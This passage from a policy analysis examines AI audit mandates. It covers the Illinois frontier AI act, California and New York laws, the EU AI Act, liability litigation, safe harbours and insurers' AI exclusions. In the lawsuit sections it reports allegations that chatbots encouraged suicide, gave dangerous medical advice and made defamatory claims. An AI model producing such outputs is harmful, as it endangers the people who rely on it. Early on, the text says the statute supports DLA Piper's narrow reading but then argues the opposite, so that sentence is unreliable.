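Law firms disagree about how much of the act the auditor has to check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general, as do Cooley and Latham & Watkins. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the "framework requirements".

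The statute's wording supports DLA Piper's reading. Section 10 calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so the auditor has to consider more than the framework. The section also requires companies to produce a transparency report for each new model and to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

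The required audit does not cover the deadline for reporting serious incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, because these are in Sections 15 and 20. An auditor would check whether a developer followed its own plan for responding to incidents, because the framework must include one, but would not have to check whether the developer told the state about an incident within 72 hours. A developer can ask for a wider audit, and a reader of the audit report should check whether it did.

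The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate, so the problem of vague commitments remains. The act goes beyond the framework only in requiring a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given real power to implement the framework. An auditor could report that a safety chief has no authority to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that authority.

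The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The act does not require a licence or an exam, and it does not name a body to decide whether an auditor is competent.

Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would. The act also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer.

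Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require them to read sensitive files on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions protect secrets, but auditors who cannot take notes will find it hard to show later why they reached their conclusions.

The signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity.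 It must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

DLA Piper points out that the state has no explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted copy "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. Without an unredacted copy, the attorney general would struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

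The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report or breaking its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. A first penalty might cost no more than a moderate-assurance audit, so the fine alone gives a rich developer little reason to buy a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the larger fines for repeat violations would probably matter more.

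The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act sets a deadline for developers to publish an audit report but none for auditors to finish it, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

Illinois has avoided one of New York City's mistakes. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone will be able to see if a well-known developer is missing.

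### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Both require large developers to publish a framework, but neither requires an audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework and transparency requirements as identical. These disclosures may embarrass a developer that uses no outside evaluators, but neither law requires it to hire one.

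Both states had considered going further. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an earlier California bill would have required annual audits by independent assessors and imposed much steeper penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's AI policy working group later recommended third-party audits.

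New York's original RAISE Act required an annual compliance audit and a published, redacted report, but the amended law dropped this requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the change to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. A coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* had argued that audits would slow innovation and keep new companies out of the market. The second objection is weak against the Illinois law, because a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.2% of that revenue.

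A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May would restore an annual check and fix several weaknesses of the Illinois version. The verifier would have to say where a framework is too unclear to assess, whether the developer's redactions are lawful, and whether the developer's public statements conflict with the findings. State officials could inspect the unredacted report. Developers could choose their own verifier at first, but from 2029 they would have to use a state-accredited one. In July DLA Piper still described the Illinois act as the only AI law in the US with a third-party audit requirement, although New York City's hiring law also has one.

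### Capable models below the threshold

Illinois, California and New York all define a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it. This definition can miss highly capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

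The Illinois act counts later training as well as the first run. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 to improve the model afterwards, the total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Another update of 2 × 10^25 would take the model over it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that its figures include later training, so later training does not explain them.

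Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models. In the same online discussion, Vladimir Nesov noted that its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. A single model over the threshold would make Anthropic a large frontier developer and require it to hire an auditor. However, the framework only has to apply to the developer's *frontier* models, so the audit could leave out a widely used model just below the threshold. A rival that trained only efficient models could avoid the audit altogether.

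Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why computing power has become a poorer guide to a model's capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of the total computing power, and increasing that amount reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also improve models in ways that rules often don't count. For example, a developer could use a very large model to write training material for a smaller one. The Illinois act counts the operations used to train the smaller model but does not mention those used to write the material.

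Officials also cannot easily check the count, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Illinois will therefore depend largely on developers to say which of their models qualify. New York City had to rely on employers in a similar way, but Illinois has far fewer companies to watch and can start from a published list.

McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, and it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers because it thinks its training is more efficient. The lower threshold would cover more models that pose little danger, but the revenue test would still exempt small companies. The lower threshold would also become outdated if training kept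 getting more efficient.

Legislators could measure capability more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss would show gains from better methods that a count of operations misses, but it does not capture what the model learns in later training, when developers teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A simpler solution for audits would be to apply the law to every large developer's most capable models, regardless of how the developer trained them.

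### What the EU leaves to the provider

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies than the Illinois law but seldom requires them to hire an outside assessor. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products, must carry out or take part in this check. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body in the breast implant case.

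| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
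| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already need an outside assessment | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore assess its own product, even though New York City requires an outside audit of similar software. The company must document how the software meets the Act's requirements, and the authorities can later examine those records and penalise the company for breaches. But it doesn't have to hire an outside auditor to check the records before it sells the software.

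Under the rule on biometrics, demand for outside assessment depends partly on the standards committees. Until they finish the relevant harmonised standards, a provider of an emotion-recognition system will generally need a notified body to assess it. Once the standards are available, a provider that follows them in full can do the assessment itself. Better standards would give auditors clearer criteria, but auditors could also lose clients that choose to assess their own systems.

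The AI Act mostly adds work to existing audits of regulated products. A notified body that assesses software for finding tumours in X-rays will also have to consider the Act's requirements. This should support some skilled auditors, but many will work for established product certifiers, and their experience with medical devices may not help them audit a frontier developer.

Cooley cites the EU Act and the Illinois law as signs of growing interest in verification. Vietnam's AI law, which Cooley also cites, is a closer match because it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

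### Federal proposals and the developers' positions

Congress could replace state audit rules or extend them nationwide. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper. Large frontier developers would have to hire these organisations as auditors. California's SB 813 leaves the use of such organisations voluntary.

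The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, released for comment before a formal bill is introduced. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one. Auditors therefore cannot yet count on federal demand.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. OpenAI also supports using the laws of Illinois, California and New York as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Supporting these laws makes commercial sense for a large company, because similar state laws are cheaper to follow than conflicting ones, and a mandate makes rivals pay for audits too. Their support still suggests that the audits are workable, since both companies would have to undergo them.

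Anthropic has also circulated its own draft federal bill. It would rely on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This reporting requirement is stronger than the one in the Illinois act, under which the auditor reports to the developer and the state receives a redacted copy.

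The draft is weaker on what the government can do next. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

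Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws, so a federal bill could reduce demand for audits if it replaced the Illinois duty with a weaker one. The Illinois act lets developers follow a federal law instead only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no such condition. Congress can still override the Illinois condition by expressly preempting state law.

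## Whether legal liability gives companies a reason to be audited

A company may want an audit even where no law requires one, because it expects lawsuits. The argument that liability creates demand for audits has four premises:

1. People whom AI systems harm win lawsuits or obtain settlements.
2. The companies that have to pay can afford audits.
3. An audit reduces what a company can expect to pay in claims by more than the audit costs.
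4. Companies notice this and hire auditors.

Lawsuits over AI are increasing, which supports the premise about claims. Whether the premise about savings holds depends heavily on how legislators write the rules. There is little evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by hiring auditors.

### Lawsuits over AI harm

Suppose the customer who suffered liver damage sues the company that sells the pharmacy chatbot. In a *negligence* claim, the customer must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. *Product liability* covers harm from defective products and is often strict, so the customer would have to prove that the chatbot was defective but not that the company was careless. American courts often judge a product's design by comparing its risks with its benefits,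 which raises some of the same questions as a negligence claim.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first tests of whether a chatbot is a product. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

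The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes and because Walters had not shown that the company was careless.

The largest of these outcomes came in August 2025, when a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, although the jury held the driver mostly responsible. About $200 million of this was *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Tesla said it would appeal.

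Many more cases are undecided. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced 13 new complaints in two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that families of people who died are also suing the company in San Francisco, and that courts have yet to decide whether it is responsible.

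The main obstacle for these plaintiffs is causation, because a person usually acts between the chatbot's answer and the harm. A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this defence, victims will struggle to win whenever a user deliberately hurts someone else.

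The defence would help the pharmacy chatbot company much less, since the company sells dosage advice and knows that customers will follow it. Defendants in California also can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, because AB 316, which the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) lists as pending, has since become law. A lawsuit can cost a company money even if the plaintiff doesn't win at trial. OpenAI spent almost two years defending the Walters case, and Character.AI settled before any jury heard the evidence against it.

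### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. The developer of a defective component can also be liable, so a patient could sue both the chatbot company and the developer of its language model.

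The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss on its own, so the retailer whose customer-service agent pays out wrong refunds would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

The biggest change for auditors concerns evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

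Under these rules, a careful company still has to pay for a defective product, so an audit that merely documents good intentions is worth less. An audit that finds defects while the company can still fix them is worth more. So is an audit of compliance with mandatory safety rules, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches them. A company may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A clean audit supports the defence only modestly, because the auditor may have missed something that another expert would have found.

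### Whether the companies that pay can afford audits

A pharmacy, the company that supplies its chatbot and the developer of the underlying language model could all be defendants in the same case. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarizes a 2024 panel of lawyers, insurers and technology executives, and reports that litigation over cyberattacks could shift from the companies that attackers break into to the developers whose AI the attackers used. Such a shift would strengthen the argument for audits, since large developers can pay for them most easily. However, a developer can try to use contracts to pass the cost of claims to its business customers, many of which are small.

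The threat of a lawsuit means little to a company that could not pay the damages. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the catastrophe.

This gap discourages expensive safeguards more than it discourages audits. For the developer worth $2 billion, a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.95%, because expected losses would fall by $1 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, a fall to 0.998% would be enough. The developer therefore still has a reason to buy an audit that works reasonably well, but a start-up worth $2 million does not, because its expected loss from the same catastrophe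 is just $20,000.

Character.AI shows that a well-known AI company can run out of money while families are seeking compensation from companies like it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company was bankrupt by October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause. But in a bankruptcy, people with claims generally have to share what is left with the company's other creditors. Managers who expect bankruptcy also have less reason to pay for an audit that would reduce claims years later.

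*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophes. Punitive damages could help if courts awarded them after smaller accidents that might easily have been far worse, while the company could still pay. A court would then have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, which would be difficult and easy to dispute.

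### How an audit can help or hurt in court

An audit can help a company defend a negligence claim. If an independent pharmacist tests a chatbot's dosage advice and the company corrects every serious error, the company has good evidence that it took reasonable care. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers, and an outside auditor's account of such efforts would probably be more convincing than the company's own.

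The same report can hurt the company in court if it ignored the auditor's findings. Suppose the auditor warned in March that the chatbot overlooked paracetamol in cold remedies, and the customer went to hospital in June. The customer's lawyer could use the report to prove that the company knew about the danger, instead of having to argue that it should have known. A jury might also award punitive damages. The October complaints against OpenAI already cite warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as evidence that the company knew its products were dangerous.

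A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to commission an audit, but this is risky because negligence law also covers dangers that a company should have discovered. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugboats had them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cheap test of dosage advice, but it is less likely to apply it to audits in general while experts disagree about what an AI audit should include.

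A company can also have its lawyers commission the audit and claim that the report is confidential legal advice, but a court may reject that claim. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. Even if the court accepts the claim, the company usually cannot show a jury the favourable parts of a report and hide the rest. An audit that stays secret also doesn't help customers or the public.

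### How California gave up immunity

Legislators can make audits more attractive with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated condition. California's SB 813, which became the law on designating independent verification organisations, began with a very generous safe harbour, but legislators reduced it over 18 months to a rule about evidence.

| Version | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | What an injured person would have to do |
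|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Produce evidence that it did not |
| January 2026 | None stated | Prove the claim in the usual way |
| September 2026, as signed | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim | Prove the claim in the usual way, with the audit as possible evidence for either side |

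Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, a private body approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. The certificate would have protected the developer and any company or person using the AI, even if they were negligent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

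The committee's analysis argued that immunity would make companies less careful. After certification, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Companies using certified AI would have a reason to avoid looking, because evidence that they knew of a danger might help someone prove intentional misconduct. Certifiers could compete for clients by offering easier standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation.

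The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs and so benefit from lawsuits, objected that immunity was unnecessary. They argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed a certifier's standards if those were good, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of poor standards. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The developer would have escaped liability even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the drone's certificate.

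Business groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain from immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on international standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, was its main organised supporter and considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to certify AI. Immunity would have given Fathom's potential clients a strong reason to pay for its services.

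In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace immunity with a *rebuttable presumption* of due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. This would have given companies little extra protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and one in a strict product liability case does not have to prove carelessness. A senate committee held this version back on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy.

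The California Senate's floor analysis of the January 2026 version of SB 813 lists no liability protection. It quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", which was a fair criticism by then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the words "relevant to, but not conclusive of" came from amendments that the bill's author accepted in July 2026. Some developers evidently did not need immunity to support the bill, since Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the final version.

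The final clause probably adds little, since a judge would normally have let a jury hear about a competent audit anyway. It applies to an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", according to the text on GovBuddy. The state agency has until 2028 to write the scheme's criteria, so companies cannot yet be sure which audits will qualify. The clause also refers only to the fact that an audit took place, and does not settle how much of the auditor's report a jury can see or how a court should treat a company that commissioned a good audit and ignored it.

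### What an audit has to save

An invented example illustrates the difference between immunity and an evidence rule. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot company has a 5% chance each year of losing a $4 million judgment, so its expected cost is $200,000 a year, leaving out legal fees. An annual audit costs $100,000.

Under the immunity version of SB 813, certification would remove almost all of the $200,000, so the company would be about $100,000 better off even if the auditor found nothing and the chatbot became no safer.

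Under the evidence rule, the audit has to halve the expected cost to pay for itself. It could do this by lowering the chance of losing from 5% to 2.5%, or by lowering the likely judgment from $4 million to $2 million. Smaller reductions in both would also work, since a 3.5% chance of a $2.8 million judgment has an expected cost of $98,000.

An audit that serves only as evidence is unlikely to save a company enough to cover the auditor's fee. If it made a jury slightly more sympathetic and reduced an expected liability cost of $200,000 by 10%, it would save $20,000. A 10% reduction would cover a $100,000 fee only if the company's expected claims were at least $1 million a year, such as a 5% chance of a $20 million judgment. The largest developers may face claims on that scale, but most companies that sell chatbots probably do not.

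The audit is more likely to pay for itself if it prevents accidents. Suppose the auditor finds the paracetamol error, and a $40,000 repair lowers the chance of a judgment from 5% to 1%. The expected cost falls by $160,000, which covers both the audit and the repair with $20,000 to spare. If the company ignores the finding and a jury raises the judgment to $6 million for that reason, the expected cost rises to $300,000. An audit therefore makes financial sense mainly for a company willing to act on the findings, although the company has to pay the auditor before it knows whether there is anything to fix.

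With immunity, by contrast, the $40,000 repair would have saved the company nothing in court, because its certificate would already have blocked the claims. The company would have had a legal reason to make the repair only if the certifier insisted. California's final rule creates less demand for audits than immunity would have, but it creates demand for audits that find real problems.

A narrower safe harbour could increase demand for audits without leaving victims uncompensated. For example, a legislature could protect an audited company from punitive damages but not from ordinary compensation, and withdraw the protection if the company ignored a serious finding. If $1.5 million of the $4 million judgment were punitive, the protection would be worth $75,000 a year to the chatbot company, which would cover most of the cost of the audit.

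Existing safe harbours do not necessarily require an outside audit. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence to some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, which is possible without an independent auditor. Saunders-Medina reports that panellists suggested safe harbours to encourage compliance with AI governance standards. Such rules will create work for auditors only if companies need an independent check to qualify.

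### Whether companies respond by hiring auditors

Companies respond to lawsuits. Parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press. But both responded by changing their products, which addressed the alleged harm more directly than an audit would have.

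A company can also reduce claims without an audit. It can write clearer warnings, test its product privately, refuse risky customers, change its contracts or lobby for weaker laws. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lost liability provisions before it passed, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. For a large company, a successful lobbying campaign may be worth more than years of audits because it removes the liability permanently.

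Confidential settlements make it harder for companies to learn from each other's lawsuits. YouTube settled confidentially in June 2026, a month before a trial in Los Angeles over harm from social media (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). When AI companies do the same, their competitors cannot see how much the claims cost or whether an audit would have reduced that cost. In the UK government's survey, companies that bought AI assurance mostly wanted to protect their reputation, which a public lawsuit can damage even if the company wins.

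The attorneys general's complaints against OpenAI may give companies a more specific reason to hire auditors. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so a company that advertises a safe chatbot could want an auditor to check the claim before a state does. But an auditor cannot test a vague claim such as "trustworthy and reliable", and the company's lawyers may decide it is cheaper to delete the claim than to prove it.

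## How insurers are excluding or limiting AI risk

An insurer that covers lawsuits over a company's AI mistakes has a reason to want an audit, but many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. By the end of July 2026, they had more than 2,000 AI exclusions cleared for use in various states. Verisk, which wrote the standard wording, did not know how many insurers were using it.

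### One false statement and three policies

A hypothetical American kitchen equipment retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. A café owner who has not yet signed a lease asks how long she has to return a set of ovens. The agent's answer is 90 days, but the retailer's limit is 14. She buys the ovens for $60,000, the lease falls through on day 40, and she sues when the retailer refuses to take the ovens back.

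The retailer might first turn to its commercial general liability policy, which covers bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and certain other wrongs, such as defamation (Coverage B). The café owner lost money, but she was not hurt and her property is intact, so the insurer would probably refuse the claim even if a human had given the wrong answer. A cyber policy is unlikely to help either, because nobody broke into the retailer's systems. Errors and omissions insurance, if the retailer has it, is the most likely to pay, because it covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in a company's services.

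If that policy does not mention AI, the retailer has silent cover. The insurer would probably have to treat the agent's mistake like an employee's and pay the damages and the retailer's lawyers, even though it never asked about the agent or charged for it. The law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026), expects other ordinary policies to cover AI losses too. For example, employment practices insurance may pay when a hiring tool discriminates. The AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover. The Washington think tank CSIS cites the estimate in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026).

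If the errors and omissions policy has an AI exclusion, however, the insurer can refuse the claim, and the retailer has to pay the $60,000 and its legal costs itself.

### What the exclusions remove

Verisk's ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it made three optional AI exclusions available for general liability insurance (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes Coverage A and Coverage B for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, and CG 35 08 applies to injury or damage from a company's products and completed work. According to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses.

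A loss can "arise out of" AI even if AI played only a small part in it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to deny the claim.

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for errors and omissions policies and policies that protect company directors. Berkley defines AI to include systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the exclusion could apply to sales-forecasting software as well as a chatbot. The exclusion also applies if a policyholder fails to spot AI content that someone else made. The proposed wording, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025, covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points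 out that an insurer could then refuse a claim because the person suing mentions AI, even if the policyholder never used it.

Which exclusion matters depends on the harm that the false statement causes.

| What the retailer's agent does | Ordinary policy most likely to pay | Verisk's CG 40 47 | Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the café owner the wrong return period | Errors and omissions | No effect, because it applies to general liability policies | Removes the cover |
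| Tells customers that a rival is under investigation for fraud | General liability, Coverage B | Removes the cover | No effect, because Berkley wrote it for other policies |
| Gives wrong wiring instructions that start a fire | General liability, Coverage A | Removes the cover | No effect, for the same reason |

Courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, as Jones Day notes. But as of July no leading case had tested the AI exclusions, so the retailer might have to sue its insurer to find out whether it was covered.

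Some insurers keep AI losses in the policy but cap them with a *sub-limit*. A $5 million policy might pay at most $250,000 for AI losses. That would cover the café owner's loss, but not the $3 million lost by 50 customers who received the same wrong answer. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through revised definitions or new questions on the application form, which a customer can easily miss at renewal.

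### Exclusions filed, approved and in use

Insurers licensed in a state generally have to file new policy wording with the state's insurance regulator, but they may never use the wording they file. Three large insurers, AIG, Great American and Berkley, filed for AI exclusions in 2025. According to *The coverage gap* (aicentral), AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase over time, but added that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed by April 2026.

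State insurance commissioners granted more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to the best-known figure on approvals. CSIS traces this figure to a single news report, The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, published on 23 April 2026. Later accounts differ on whose requests the figure covers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* ties it to Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, while CSIS refers to subsidiaries of large insurers in general.

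On either account, the figure is a share of requests, so it is a poor guide to how many customers have lost cover. An insurer with five subsidiaries that each file in 40 states makes 200 requests. Regulators could approve 170 of them before the insurer changed any policy.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning that an insurer can use the wording in that state. One record could correspond to no policies or to 50,000, so the September headline that the exclusion is "already on thousands" of policies misreads the count. The count may also miss specialist insurers outside the licensed market, which generally do not have to file their wording.

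PYMNTS reports that the exclusions began taking effect in some policies in January. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Most business policies run for a year, so a company that renewed in December 2025 may not see an exclusion until December 2026. Insurers also have a commercial reason not to add exclusions, because a customer who loses cover at renewal may move to a rival. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin still expects most types of cover to include some version of an AI exclusion soon.

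### Why insurers are withdrawing

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much each will cost, but it has little data on either for AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, most answers were based on opinion, partly because insurers collected little information about their customers' use of AI.

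The few known cases involve very different sums. Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount for a bereaved passenger, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. A solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary falsely said that a state attorney general was suing the company. CSIS also includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in the range, but that settlement is a poor guide to the cost of a chatbot's false statements.

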